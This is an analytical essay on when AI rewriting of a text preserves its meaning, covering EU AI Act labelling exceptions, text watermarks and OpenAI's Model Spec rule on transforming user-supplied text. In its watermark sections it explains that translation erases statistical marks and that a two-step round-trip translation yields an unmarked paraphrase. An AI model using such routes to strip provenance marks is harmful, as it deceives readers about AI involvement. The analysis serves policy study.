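# Deciding when an AI transformation of text preserves its meaning

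## What could it mean for a rewritten text to keep its meaning?

A rewritten text preserves meaning when it conveys what the original conveyed. Translators, editors, teachers marking a student's summary and lawyers restating a clause all depend on this idea. Language models now do a lot of this rewriting, taking an existing text (the source) and returning another (the output). This operation is called a transformation, and it includes translation, paraphrase, editing and summary. Some rules treat an AI system's transformation of a text more leniently than text the system writes afresh, provided the transformation preserves the meaning. Anyone applying such a rule has to decide whether it does, and after decades of work scholars still disagree about what would settle that question.

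An invented scrap of a drug leaflet is enough to show the difficulty. The source reads:

> The drug may reduce pain in some adults. Patients should not take more than four tablets a day.

Suppose an AI system returns four different outputs.

- Reworded: "In some adults, the drug may ease pain. Patients should take no more than four tablets a day."
- Hedge dropped: "The drug reduces pain in adults. Patients should not take more than four tablets a day."
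- Negation dropped: "The drug may reduce pain in some adults. Patients should take more than four tablets a day."
- French: "Ce médicament peut soulager la douleur chez certains adultes. Les patients ne doivent pas prendre plus de quatre comprimés par jour."

Most people would accept the rewording and reject the version without "not". Counting shared words would not lead to the same judgment. The version with the dangerous dose keeps seventeen of the source's eighteen words and the harmless rewording keeps sixteen, while the French translation, which a pharmacist might readily hand out, shares only one ("patients"). Wahle (2025) makes the same point in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*. "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" have no words in common but mean the same thing, whereas deleting "not" from "Do not postpone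 what you seek to do" reverses the advice.

### Layers of meaning

A text has several layers of meaning, and a rewrite can change one without changing the others. Much of the disagreement about whether a rewrite keeps a text's meaning comes from treating meaning as one thing.

Propositional content is what a text states to be the case, apart from its tone, style and effect on the reader. Philosophers often describe it using possible worlds, which are all the ways things might be. The content of a sentence determines the set of worlds in which it is true. This works well enough for the claim about pain but less well for the line about tablets, because that line is an instruction, and people don't normally call instructions true or false. For an instruction, it helps to ask what conduct it rules out. A patient who takes five tablets goes against the source but does what the version without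 "not" recommends, so that version reverses the content of the second sentence and leaves the first unchanged.

Commitment is how strongly and how widely a text asserts something, and small words such as "may", "some", "often" and "roughly" set it. To test whether a rewrite has strengthened a claim, Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, proposes looking for a situation that the source permits and the rewrite rules out. Suppose a text puts a mineral's water content at "roughly 1.5 percent" and an editor replaces "roughly" with "exactly". If the real figure is 1.49 percent, the original can still be right, but the edited version is wrong. An editor or a program can apply this test without knowing the real value. Kaliutau adds, following the philosopher Paul Grice, that a stronger claim needs more evidence even when it is true.

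The leaflet without its hedge fails the test. If a trial found that the drug does no better than a dummy pill, "reduces pain" would be false, but "may reduce pain" would still be true as a statement of what was possible on the evidence at the time. The loss of "some" is harder to judge. "Adults" on its own does not quite mean "all adults", since people accept general statements that have exceptions, and a defender of the edit could argue that a drug that helps most adults still "reduces pain in adults". A drug that helps one adult in fifty would be a better counterexample.

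The French output raises the commitment problem, though no single word shows it. ISO and IEC, which publish most international technical standards, define the strength of such phrases because engineers rely on them. Their English drafting rules (ISO/IEC, 2021) define "should not" as "it is not recommended that" and reserve "shall not" for prohibitions. Their French rules (ISO/IEC, 2018) use "ne doit pas" for prohibitions and "il convient de ne pas" for negative recommendations, which they note discourage an option without forbidding it. By those conventions, "ne doivent pas prendre" has turned advice into a ban.

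Unlike someone reading a technical standard, a patient who reads "should not take more than four tablets" in a leaflet probably understands four as the limit, and "il convient de ne pas prendre" would sound stiff to that patient. A translator could defend "ne doivent pas" because it prompts the same caution as the English.

"Peut" poses a different problem, because the translator has little choice. In English, ISO/IEC reserve "may" for permission and "can" for possibility, and they warn in both languages that the French verb "pouvoir" covers both. The leaflet's "may reduce pain" breaks their rule, since it expresses possibility. In the *QRD product information annotated template*, the European Medicines Agency's standard wording for leaflets across the EU, a medicine "can cause side effects" and each common side effect "may affect up to 1 in 10 people". The agency's French *QRD product information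 template* has "peut provoquer" for "can cause". A French reader of the pain leaflet therefore cannot tell whether the English had "may reduce" or "can reduce". The difference is small, but "can" suggests that somebody has seen the drug work, while "may" leaves open that it never will.

A text can also imply things it doesn't state. Philosophers call this implicature, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines implicating something as meaning it "by saying something else". Its standard example is "Some athletes smoke", from which listeners gather that not all of them do. A speaker can add "Indeed, all do" without contradiction, so the sentence never strictly stated that some athletes don't smoke. The leaflet's "some adults" similarly leads a reader to expect that the drug fails in other adults. Rewriting it as "some adults, possibly all" would not contradict the source, but it would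 change what the reader expects. Requests can also be implied. "Can you pass the salt?" is a question in form, but Wahle counts it as a paraphrase of "Please pass me the salt" in conversation, where both serve to get the salt.

Tone and register (the level of formality) matter less in the leaflet. "Ease" is a little less formal than "reduce", and "médicament" lacks the association with narcotics that "drug" has. Users often ask an AI system to change tone or register, so a test that penalised every such change would fail outputs that did what the user asked.

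The last layer is the effect on the reader. The philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished between saying something, asserting it by saying it, and persuading someone by asserting it, a division that *Austin vs. Searle on locutionary and illocutionary acts* (2024) describes as the central pillar of his theory of speech. Effects are the least predictable part, because they depend on who is reading and under what conditions. EMA's guidance to leaflet writers gives two examples from user tests. Test readers did not understand "affects more than 1 in 100 but less than 1 in 10" well, so EMA tells writers to use "may affect up to 1 in 10 people" instead. On its own, the preferred phrase is less informative, since a side effect that affects one person in 5,000 also affects "up to 1 in 10". EMA gave up some of the sentence's content so that patients would understand the rest. In the second example, the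 key explaining what "common" and "rare" mean misled readers when it came before the list of side effects. Comparing sentences would not catch this problem, because the key's wording is the same wherever it appears on the page.

Set against these layers, the four outputs look like this.

| Output | Propositional content | Commitment | What is implied | Tone and register | Likely effect on a patient |
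|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded | Kept | Kept | Kept | Slightly plainer | Same |
| Hedge dropped | Same topic and direction | Much stronger and wider | "Not all adults" is gone | More confident | Expects relief |
| Negation dropped | Dose limit reversed | Kept | "Four is safe" is gone | Same | May overdose |
| French | Kept | Dose advice arguably firmer; "may" blurred | Kept | Close | Probably the same |

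### When do two texts count as the same?

The layers provide terms for describing a change, but they don't settle how much change is too much. Research on paraphrase gives several answers. Wahle defines paraphrases as units of language that "carry the same meaning" but can differ in words and structure. *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics* (Gohsen, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the field has no universally agreed definition. It quotes definitions ranging from conveying "the same meaning", to "approximately the same meaning", to talking about the same situation in a different way. The hedge-free leaflet would meet the loosest of these definitions but not the strictest.

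Bhagat and Hovy (2013), in *What Is a Paraphrase?*, trace the split to two traditions. In logic, paraphrases must be strictly equivalent in meaning, while linguists accept approximate equivalence. Bhagat and Hovy call the approximate kind quasi-paraphrase and concede that it is hard to define, so they list 25 operations that produce it. In practice, the standard has become even looser. Gohsen and colleagues include caption rewriting among the tasks where similar meaning is good enough. In their example, the rewrite of "Twelfth century illustration of a man digging" adds that the man is an English serf, which nothing in the original implies.

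The strict tradition has a precise tool in entailment. Text A entails text B if B must be true whenever A is true. "My chihuahua is sick" entails "My dog is sick", but not the reverse, since the dog might be a poodle. According to *Paraphrase Identification with Deep Learning* (2022), researchers on entailment often treat two texts as having the same meaning when each entails the other. This two-way entailment is the usual logical stand-in for the everyday notion of sameness of meaning.

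*Reluctant Paraphrase* uses a weaker rule that requires only one-way entailment, so two sentences count as paraphrases if one is true in every world where the other is true. The choice between this rule and the two-way test decides the hard case in the leaflet. Any world in which the drug reduces pain in adults is, near enough, a world in which it may reduce pain in some adults. The version without its hedge therefore passes the weaker rule, because it entails the source, but fails the two-way test, because the source does not entail it. The version without "not" fails both. Other scholars would less readily call one-way entailment paraphrase. The classification in *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) runs from identical wording at one extreme to entailment and non-paraphrase at the other.

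Even the strict test is open to dispute, because entailment depends on how people read the words. Wahle observes that "We met at the club" matches "We met at the nightclub" only if the club is a nightclub. Similarly, chihuahua owners may use "my dog" and "my chihuahua" interchangeably when everyone knows which animal they mean, but "dogs" can't always replace "chihuahuas", since someone who dislikes chihuahuas may be very fond of dogs. People disagree about such pairs, and Wahle considers their disagreement a feature of meaning that a good system should account for, though others might attribute it to careless reading.

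Some programs that check meaning test for entailment. Others compute a similarity score, a number for how alike two texts are, from shared words or from embeddings (lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar uses lie close together). Still others are AI judges, language models prompted to decide whether an output preserves the meaning of its source. Kaliutau's judges, for instance, had to compare the two texts without checking either against outside knowledge. A false approval occurs when any of these programs approves an output that changed the meaning.

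### What each kind of transformation usually touches

A light edit corrects grammar, spelling and clumsy phrasing. It should change only the tone, so an author who asked for smoother prose has little reason to check whether a "may" has been dropped. Paraphrase replaces the wording and often the sentence structure, so it nearly always changes the tone, and a change in emphasis can change what the text implies. Even the good rewording of the leaflet moves "in some adults" to the front, which encourages the reader to think of a definite group of people whom the drug might help.

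Translation replaces every word and has to work with the distinctions available in the second language. Commitment and register are the layers most at risk, as "peut" and "ne doivent pas" illustrate. ISO/IEC require the language versions of a standard to be "technically equivalent and structurally identical", which makes sense because readers of a standard need the same requirements in the same clauses. The same rule would be odd for a poem and questionable for a leaflet that has to be clear to worried people.

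Summarization differs from the other transformations because it removes content on purpose. Wahle describes it as building a shorter text with approximately the same meaning as a longer one. Every real summary fails the two-way test, since nobody could recover the full source from it, so it is reasonable to require only that the source entail the summary. "Take up to four tablets a day for pain" is short and mostly faithful, but a reader would assume that the drug works, which the source does not entail. The direction of the test matters because the hedge-free leaflet entails its source, so a checker that ran the test backwards would approve it.

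### Who needs a verdict

Regulators need to judge whether a rewrite preserves meaning when they decide which AI-made changes to a text call for a label; the EU's AI Act, for example, exempts "standard editing" from its duty to mark AI output. Developers need the same judgement when they decide what an assistant may do with text that a user supplies, including text the assistant would refuse to write itself. Authors rely on it when they let a model polish their work and put their names to the result, and patients rely on it, without knowing, when they read a machine-translated leaflet. These groups care about different aspects of meaning, so one test may not serve them all. A regulator might accept a changed adverb that a pharmacologist would not, and a developer may care mainly about whether the output is more dangerous than the input. Errors can also spread to later readers. Kaliutau points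 out that once an automatic check has certified a rewrite, the next reader may see only the certificate and never the qualifier that was dropped. He cites a study of health news by Petroc Sumner and colleagues, in which 81% of stories overstated a causal claim when the university's press release had done so, against 18% when it had not.

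## How do labelling rules decide which AI changes count?

In the European Union, which AI changes count can determine whether a company has broken the law. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems, meaning those who develop the systems and offer them under their own name, to mark the text, images, audio and video their systems generate. The mark only has to be machine-readable, so a reader may not see it. It can be a watermark hidden in the content or a signed note in a file's metadata, and the provider must also supply a way to detect it. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026), the purpose is to help people recognise content that AI has generated or altered, and so reduce the risk of deception.

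The duty began to apply on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December 2026 for systems that were already on the market. According to the European Commission's FAQ page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, national authorities will do most of the enforcing, and fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

### The exceptions

Article 50(2) separates tools such as spelling checkers from programs that, for example, turn a press release into a news story. It exempts a system to the extent that it performs "an assistive function for standard editing". It also exempts a system that does not substantially alter "the input data or the semantics thereof", where "semantics" means meaning. Both phrases appear in the European Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026), which contains its final guidelines on the article. A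 further exception, for police work, does not depend on meaning.

The "or" before "semantics" affects whether a translation needs a mark. A good French translation of the drug leaflet keeps the meaning but replaces nearly every word of the input. It is exempt if a system has to preserve only one of the two, but needs a mark if the system has to preserve both. Ordinary English favours the second, stricter reading, since a person who doesn't eat meat or fish eats neither. The Commission also reads it strictly, and considers an alteration substantial if "the input data or its semantics have been manipulated significantly". The meaning has to count separately in cases like the leaflet without its "not", where almost all of the input is unchanged.

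The clause is also odd because it refers to input data "provided by the deployer", and under the Act a private person who uses AI for personal purposes is not a deployer. Taken literally, the exception would cover a law firm that uses AI to polish a letter but not a pensioner who does the same with a personal letter. None of the Commission's text examples makes that distinction, and it is hard to see what purpose it would serve.

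### The Commission's test

Paragraphs 89 to 92 of the guidelines explain how to apply the exceptions. The European Commission defines standard editing as preparing existing content for publication or distribution without generating new content. This includes removing obvious grammatical errors and making a text meet layout or accessibility requirements. Editing is no longer standard if substantive or structural changes affect the content's "meaning, style or intent". For substantial alteration, the Commission lists the factors to weigh as format, type of media, style, and changes that affect meaning, style or intent. It says each decision "requires a case-specific assessment".

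This test is wider than one of preserved meaning. A rewrite could pass the two-way entailment test and still need a mark because it turned an official notice into a chatty one. The Commission doesn't set a threshold for "significantly", weight the factors or explain how to compare the two texts. Lawyers are used to standards like these, which become more definite as courts decide cases, but developers who have to build the rule into a product have much less guidance.

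The developer may also have to decide whether to mark a text before it is finished. A general chatbot can correct commas and write whole articles, and under paragraph 92 the duty falls away only for content that it altered in a minor way, so the provider has to assess each output separately. But the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), which providers can sign voluntarily to show that they comply, encourages model developers to build watermarking into the model itself. Such watermarking works while the model is generating the text, when there is no finished output to compare with the source. The Code also permits watermarks added afterwards, which would leave time for a comparison. A simpler method is to decide by the type of request, for example by marking text from a "rewrite" button but not from a "translate" button, but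 that abandons the case-specific assessment.

Providers could avoid deciding which changes count by marking all text that AI has changed, since the exceptions lift the duty to mark but do not forbid marking. This would harm people such as an author whose essay is detected as AI-made after AI corrected her commas. The Code allows but does not require providers to design detectors that show how much of a text AI changed, and where.

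### The reversal on translation

The European Commission changed its position on whether AI translations must be marked. Its *Draft Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* listed "AI-generated translations and summaries of text" first among its examples of semantic changes that require marking. The web page for the draft, *Draft of the guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026), is dated 8 May and invited comments until 3 June. On 20 July the Commission published the final version, which exempts translations but still requires summaries to be marked.

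| What the AI system does | Draft, May 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects grammar and spelling | No mark | No mark |
| Polishes style in minor ways | Not listed | No mark |
| Translates a text | Mark | No mark |
| Summarises a text | Mark | Mark |
| Paraphrases a text, changing "style, structure and meaning" | Not listed | Mark |
| Blurs faces in an image | Mark | No mark |
| Turns a black-and-white image into a colour one | Mark | No mark |

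The two versions define standard editing and substantial alteration in almost the same words, but their examples differ. The Commission first applied the labelling rules to translation and then exempted it, which suggests that the definitions do not settle the matter by themselves. It also exempted blurring a face, which removes information from the original, and adding colour, which supplies information the original lacked. The revised list makes more sense if the Commission had started to ask whether a kind of change is likely to deceive anyone.

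The Commission does not explain the change where it discusses the exceptions, and says in its introduction only that comments on the draft informed the final text.

The wording of the law supported the draft. A translation system selects almost every word of its output, so it is hard to argue that it doesn't substantially alter the input data. It also has to settle points that the source left open, such as whether an English "you" becomes "tu" or "vous", and it turns the leaflet's "may" into the vaguer "peut". Readers who need a translation usually can't check it against the original, so a warning is more useful to them than to readers of a spell-checked text. Translation can also deceive, because fluent French suggests a French writer, and that impression would be useful to someone running a disinformation campaign from abroad.

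The final version fits the purpose of the law better. The marking duty exists so that people can distinguish artificial content from other content, and a translated article still carries the claims and arguments of the person who wrote it. If a detector flagged it as AI-generated, many readers would conclude that a machine had made up the argument. The EU has 24 official languages, and marks on every machine translation would soon be too common to be very informative. A mark would also be a poor warning of mistakes, since it shows only that AI was involved, whether the translation is perfect or dangerous. Even in the draft, the European Commission had exempted assistive devices that help people with disabilities to communicate, reasoning that they do not alter the meaning of what the person puts in. Such a device may produce every word that the listener hears, so it was awkward to exempt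 these devices but not translation.

The exemption is defensible as policy but hard to reconcile with the Commission's own strict reading of "or". This could matter because the guidelines are not binding and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The final list is also unclear about bad translations, because its text supports two readings. The European Commission exempts polishing only if it does not change the "substance, meaning, style or messaging" of a text, then adds AI-generated translations without conditions. A provider will naturally read this as exempting all translation. But if a French translation of a leaflet dropped the negation "ne ... pas", a market surveillance authority could argue that the exception still depends on the semantics, which the system had reversed.

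The guidelines did not take effect immediately because they first had to be translated. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), issued in July, postponed formal adoption until all language versions were available and said that the guidelines would apply only from then. The Commission's official download page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), now states that they have been adopted. The page was last updated on 5 November 2026, but it gives no adoption date, only the publication date of 20 July. It offers 23 language versions, with Romanian missing. The marking duty comes from the Act, so it never depended on the guidelines being translated or adopted.

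### Publishers and the visible label

A newspaper that uses an AI translation tool may have to tell readers so even if the tool's maker is exempt from the labelling rules. Article 50(4) requires deployers, the organisations that use AI systems in their work, to disclose when AI has generated or manipulated a text that informs the public on matters of public interest. They are excused if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission's examples of texts that qualify for this exception include an article that a person wrote and AI helped to translate, provided that somebody has reviewed the translation.

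That example would be pointless if Article 50(4) never covered translations, so an unreviewed machine translation of an article about, say, a vaccine may need a visible label even though the translation tool had no duty to mark it. The Commission asks for review by a knowledgeable person who examines the substance and at least checks the facts, and it rejects superficial or purely grammatical checks. If a newsroom approves an article in English and then has AI reformulate it, the earlier approval no longer counts once the AI's intervention is "substantive". It is unclear whether translating the approved article is substantive, because the Commission has given no list of exempt operations for this rule.

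### Style inside and across languages

Every translation alters style, since it changes sentence rhythm, loses idioms, and requires choosing the level of formality again. Yet translation is exempt from marking, while a rewrite in the same language must be marked if it changes style along with structure and meaning.

Suppose a health charity asks an assistant to put the leaflet into plainer English and gets "This medicine might help some adults with pain. Don't take more than four tablets in one day." The content is much the same, but the tone is friendlier and "should not" has become the firmer "don't". Under paragraph 90, a structural change that affects "meaning, style or intent" goes beyond standard editing, so the friendlier tone could be enough to require a mark. In the list of examples, however, rewriting needs a mark when it changes "style, structure *and* meaning", so the charity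 could argue that the leaflet kept its meaning. If the charity had asked for plain French, the tone and advice would have changed in the same way, but the example on translation would have covered the result.

A defender of the guidelines could reasonably distinguish translation, where style changes are a side effect, from restyling, where they are the purpose. But this distinction depends on what the user wanted, which no program can find by comparing the source with the output. It also doesn't explain the plain French example, where the user asked for both.

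The gap allows a paraphrase to go unmarked if it is made in two steps. For example, one AI system might translate an English article into French, and another might translate the French back into English. Each translation is exempt, so the resulting English paraphrase carries no mark. If one system had produced that paraphrase directly, its provider would have had to consider marking it. Exemptions that apply to each step separately will always allow this unless someone compares the original with the final text, and the two providers have no reason to know of each other.

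### What happens to a mark that is already there

Text can also lose its mark when it moves from one tool to another. Suppose a chatbot writes a watermarked article in English and the user pastes it into an exempt translation tool. The French article is as artificial as the English one, but whether any mark survives depends on how the text was moved between the tools.

A text watermark is usually a statistical pattern. As the model picks each word, software nudges it towards a secretly chosen part of its vocabulary, and a detector with access to that choice can measure the effect over a long passage. Translation normally removes the pattern because the tool picks new words from another language, and the tool doesn't have to replace the watermark. In paragraph 59, the European Commission counts changes to existing content, "whether synthetic or not", as manipulation only when they go beyond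 standard editing, and translation is on the exempt list. The Commission separately encourages platforms, search engines and other distributors to preserve marks, but this is only advice, and the mark has normally gone by the time they handle a translated text.

Bontcheva and colleagues deal with part of the problem in the Code. Providers who sign it undertake, as far as is technically feasible, to keep existing metadata markings when their system transforms content that carries them. This could work well for a translated document file. The tool may replace the old marking where that is necessary to keep the information accurate, so a careful provider could record that the tool translated an AI-written text. But the undertaking covers only metadata, and the Code accepts that free-form text, such as a chatbot's answer copied into an email, cannot carry metadata, which leaves the watermark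 as its only mark. According to Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, an earlier draft was broader and expected providers to retain "detectable marks and other provenance signals" when their systems reused content as input.

The Code also bars signatories from offering tools meant to circumvent marks. This ban does not apply to a translation service that removes marks by accident.

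The remaining possibility is to put the burden on the provider of the chatbot that wrote the English. The provider must make its marks robust, which the European Commission defines as covering both "common alterations and adversarial attacks". Translation is surely a common alteration. But the duty applies only as far as is technically feasible, and the Code's drafters concede that watermarks in free-form text are less reliable than other marks. The Code requires these watermarks only above 200 tokens, roughly 150 English words, so a short leaflet doesn't need one. It also lets providers restrict the detector for free-form text to verified experts, including journalists, researchers and the authorities. An ordinary reader of the French article might therefore have been unable to check for the watermark even if it had survived.

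So the rules are a reasonable way to decide which AI changes count when a document has metadata and stays among signatories. When text is pasted, the mark can disappear without anyone breaking a rule.

### Rules elsewhere

Recording what was done to a text would avoid some of these problems, because no one would have to judge whether the meaning survived. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for signed metadata that can record such actions, including translation, editorial changes and routine operations such as resizing. The Code of Practice does not name the standard, but IPTC, a standards body for the news media, concludes in an analysis included in CEPIC's *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) that only C2PA's technology meets the Code's terms for signed metadata. The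 Code also encourages providers to record the type of operation their system performed. Metadata marking a French article as "translated by AI" would give a reader more information than a bare AI mark or no mark, but it is lost when someone copies the text out of the file.

In February 2026, India amended its rules for online platforms to exempt routine, good-faith editing from labelling if it does not materially alter the substance, context or meaning of the original. The amendment also permits translation, provided that no material part of the underlying content changes. The EU's list of examples has no such condition. However, the Indian labelling duty covers only audio and visual material, so the test does not apply to text on its own.

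Publishers consider who is accountable for the text when deciding which AI changes authors must declare. Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature* and several thousand other journals, does not ask authors to declare AI-assisted copy editing of their own writing. Its definition covers improvements to readability, style and tone, including changes of wording, but not generative editorial work. An author could therefore leave undeclared a change of style that might need a mark under the Commission's test. The publisher still requires a person to be accountable for the final text and the authors to agree that the edits reflect their original work.

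English Wikipedia has stricter rules. Since March 2026, its editors have barred the use of language models to write or rewrite articles, with two exceptions. Editors may accept basic copy-edits to their own prose after reviewing them, as long as the model adds no content of its own. According to the guideline, a model may go further than asked and change the meaning until the cited sources no longer support the text. Editors may also use models to translate articles from other Wikipedias if they know both languages well enough to check the result. Wikipedia and Springer Nature both rely on a person who can say what the source was supposed to mean to compare it with the output. A provider marking text under the AI Act has only the source and the request to go by, and must decide for millions of users it doesn't know.

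## When may an AI assistant transform a text it would refuse to write?

The EU's marking rules apply once an AI system has produced its output. Before that, a chatbot's developer has to decide what the assistant should do when a user asks it to translate into French a text it would refuse to write. OpenAI addresses this in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Under what OpenAI calls the transformation exception, the assistant may rework a text the user provides even if it would not have written the same words itself.

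### From "never refuse" to "limited requests"

The first draft of OpenAI's *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), published in May 2024, included a nearly unconditional rule that the assistant should never refuse to transform text the user had supplied. OpenAI wrote the draft partly to guide the people who produce training data, and they could apply this rule without thinking hard about the text. Taken literally, though, the rule covered any text.

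By February 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec divided disallowed content into classes, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* by the AI commentator Mowshowitz. The assistant could not transform "prohibited" content, which meant sexual content involving minors, even if the user supplied it. It could transform "restricted" content, such as sensitive personal data and information hazards (roughly, detailed instructions for doing something dangerous).

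The version of 27 October 2025 is more cautious. It tells the assistant to comply with "limited requests" to transform or analyse content that the user has directly provided, for example by translating, paraphrasing, summarising, classifying, encoding, formatting or correcting grammar (OpenAI, 2025). The assistant should "only output material drawn from the user's own input". It must not add new disallowed content, refine dangerous details, fill in missing parts, or clarify or correct instructions intended for harmful or illicit activities. A user who wants a translation has to provide the text itself, because a link or a title is not enough.

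The exception lifts only the rules on restricted content and on "sensitive" content such as gore and extremist material. It also covers information but not actions. If a pasted note contained the words "delete everyone else's files", the assistant could translate them into Spanish, but the exception would not let it turn them into a command and run it.

OpenAI's summaries of its revisions to the Spec are little help in tracking this rule. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe four updates between September 2025 and August 2026 without mentioning the exception, and three of the four descriptions end by referring to unspecified minor edits.

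On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the whole Model Spec around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Its release note, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), covers new guidance on context, memory and oversight, changes to some defaults, and the removal of most style guidance. The note doesn't mention the transformation exception either, but given OpenAI's earlier habits, that is weak evidence that the exception was dropped. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new versions and judges them philosophically and practically similar, with OpenAI's most basic commitments, its "red lines", unchanged. The exception therefore probably survives in some form, but the October 2025 wording is a better guide to how such a rule works than to exactly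 what OpenAI requires today.

### A condition that runs one way

OpenAI's exception for transforming text allows an assistant to summarize or classify a text it would refuse to write. A summary leaves out most of its source, and a label such as "recipe" keeps almost none of it, so the exception cannot depend on preserving meaning. The output may omit any amount of the input, but it must not add anything dangerous that the input didn't contain.

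To see how this works on something harmless, suppose that an assistant may not write jam recipes, and that a user pastes in this badly punctuated note:

> Simmer 1 kg of plums stir in the sugar after ten minutes take the pan off the heat. Fill the jars. Do not keep a jar if the lid bulges.

| Output | Meaning kept? | Anything new about making jam? | Under the exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole note in French, run-on sentence included | Yes | No | Allowed |
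| "Simmer plums, add sugar, fill jars." | In part | No | Allowed |
| "Category: recipe" | Hardly any | No | Allowed |
| The whole note, but with "stir in 750 g of sugar" | Yes, with a detail added | Yes, the quantity | Not allowed |
| The whole note, but ending "Keep a jar if the lid bulges." | Last instruction reversed | Yes, a bad instruction | Not allowed |

The version with 750 grams of sugar preserves everything in the note, but it breaks the rule because it is the most useful of the five to a cook. The last version is shorter than the source, but deleting "not" creates an instruction that the user never supplied, so the condition has to apply to what the text tells a reader. For ordinary statements, this condition is the one-way entailment expected of a faithful summary.

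OpenAI states the condition in two ways that don't quite match. Under the first, the assistant may output only material drawn from the input, so it couldn't label the note a "recipe", because the note doesn't contain that word. Under the second, it only has to avoid "adding new disallowed content", so harmless additions are fine. Since OpenAI explicitly permits classification, the second reading must apply.

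A one-way condition does not protect warnings. The short summary of the jam note passes even though it leaves out the bulging lid, which can be a sign of dangerous bacteria. An assistant could likewise drop a warning when summarising a hazardous text, satisfy the condition, and leave the reader worse off than the original would have.

The assistant may correct grammar, but this causes more trouble because the first sentence of the note is missing a full stop and has two readings. If the full stop belongs before "after", the sugar cooks for ten minutes. If it belongs before "take", the sugar goes in at the end and barely cooks. An experienced cook would choose the first because the jam is more likely to set. An assistant that chose it for that reason would have used its own knowledge of jam to repair the recipe, even though it added only a full stop and a capital letter. Translating the note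 into French requires the same choice unless the French is equally ambiguous. So although good translators normally query or fix errors, an assistant translating a text it would refuse to write should translate as someone who has never cooked would, and carry over the mistakes.

The EU's marking rules separate translation from summary, but both are acceptable under OpenAI's exception because neither has to add anything.

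### Does the user already have the text?

OpenAI's main argument for the exception is that someone who already has a text gains little from a transformed copy, so the additional risk is minimal. One of its examples is a file listing a school's alumni. The assistant would refuse to look up private phone numbers, but it should turn this file into a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers, because the user can already read them in the file. OpenAI adds that many tools without advanced AI can encode, format, spell-check or translate a text. It also points to legitimate uses such as content moderation. A moderator who can't read Arabic needs a translation to recognise a threat in Arabic.

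The argument is weaker than it looks for translation, because a user may have a text without being able to read it. For someone who knows no German, a translation of a German manual supplies nearly all the information. OpenAI's example of a translation request avoids this difficulty. In it, a user wants to know how to ask in German whether weed is legal and where to get it, and the assistant should simply provide the German. Mowshowitz complains that many new examples in the 2026 Spec have obvious answers and don't help with difficult cases, and the examples for the 2025 exception have the same fault.

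A translation can also reach people other than the user. OpenAI bars the assistant from writing a letter that plays on a particular neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. It lists that rule under restricted content, so the exception for transformations appears to apply. Suppose the user writes such a letter without help, in English, and the neighbour reads only Polish. A translation adds nothing to the letter and tells the user nothing new, but the letter can't influence the neighbour until someone translates it. OpenAI's argument about access is relevant to dangerous instructions, because most of their risk comes from what the user learns. The risk of manipulation or propaganda comes from its effect on other readers, so it hardly matters whether the user already had the text.

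The best reply is that a refusal would accomplish little. A free translation program would handle the letter in seconds. The assistant would also turn away the neighbour, if he had received the letter in English and wanted to know what it said, and a journalist investigating the campaign, because it usually can't distinguish them from the sender. OpenAI similarly leaves misuse to measures outside the model, such as monitoring for unusual activity and blocking specific requests, reasoning that the model often lacks the context to decide. It warns in its *Usage policies* (2026) that people who break its rules may lose access. This reply seems strong enough for translation.

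The argument that simpler tools could do the same job is weaker for summaries. Summarising is missing from OpenAI's list of things that simpler tools can do, and finding the few useful pages in a long technical document takes skill. Other AI systems can summarise, but they can also write such texts from scratch, so counting them would let the argument excuse almost anything. OpenAI avoids this by comparing only with tools that don't use advanced AI.

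A second objection is that tidying a text can make it easier to use. OpenAI partly concedes this, since it bars the assistant from refining dangerous details and, in a separate rule on illicit behaviour, from improving a user's plans. The assistant can still make surface corrections of the kind the jam note calls for, but these are hard to separate from changes of substance. Under the rule on illicit behaviour, the assistant should also refuse to help a user who indicates an illicit purpose, even if it would have provided the same information in another context. Two people could therefore ask for the same translation of the same text and get different answers because one of them mentioned an illicit purpose.

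The 2026 reorganisation could change this balance. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimising harm now means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. An assistant that considered those consequences might refuse to translate the letter to the neighbour, which the one-way condition allows. But it would then have to guess the purpose of every unpleasant text, and the exception is useful to moderators because the assistant normally doesn't do this.

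Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, and thinks the 2026 Spec has, if anything, widened the gap. A developer who relies on character has less need for a separate rule on transformations, since the assistant would presumably consider each time who has the text and what a translation would add. That approach may work better for the neighbour's letter, but it is less attractive to a company that wants to know in advance whether the assistant will translate ten thousand threats for its moderators.

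### Should texts with the same meaning get the same verdict?

The exception lets an assistant treat the same text differently depending on whether it writes the text or only transforms it. By contrast, it is natural to want a safety filter, which decides what an AI system refuses, to treat requests with the same meaning alike, whatever their wording or language. Otherwise a Portuguese speaker might be refused help that an English speaker gets, or get dangerous help that an English speaker is refused.

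One of OpenAI's red lines for ChatGPT and its other consumer products is that localisation should never override any rule above the weakest level of its Model Spec, except to comply with the law. An answer about cannabis could therefore differ between Berlin and Singapore, but asking in German instead of English should not loosen a safety rule. OpenAI encourages businesses that build on its models to follow the same principle but doesn't require it.

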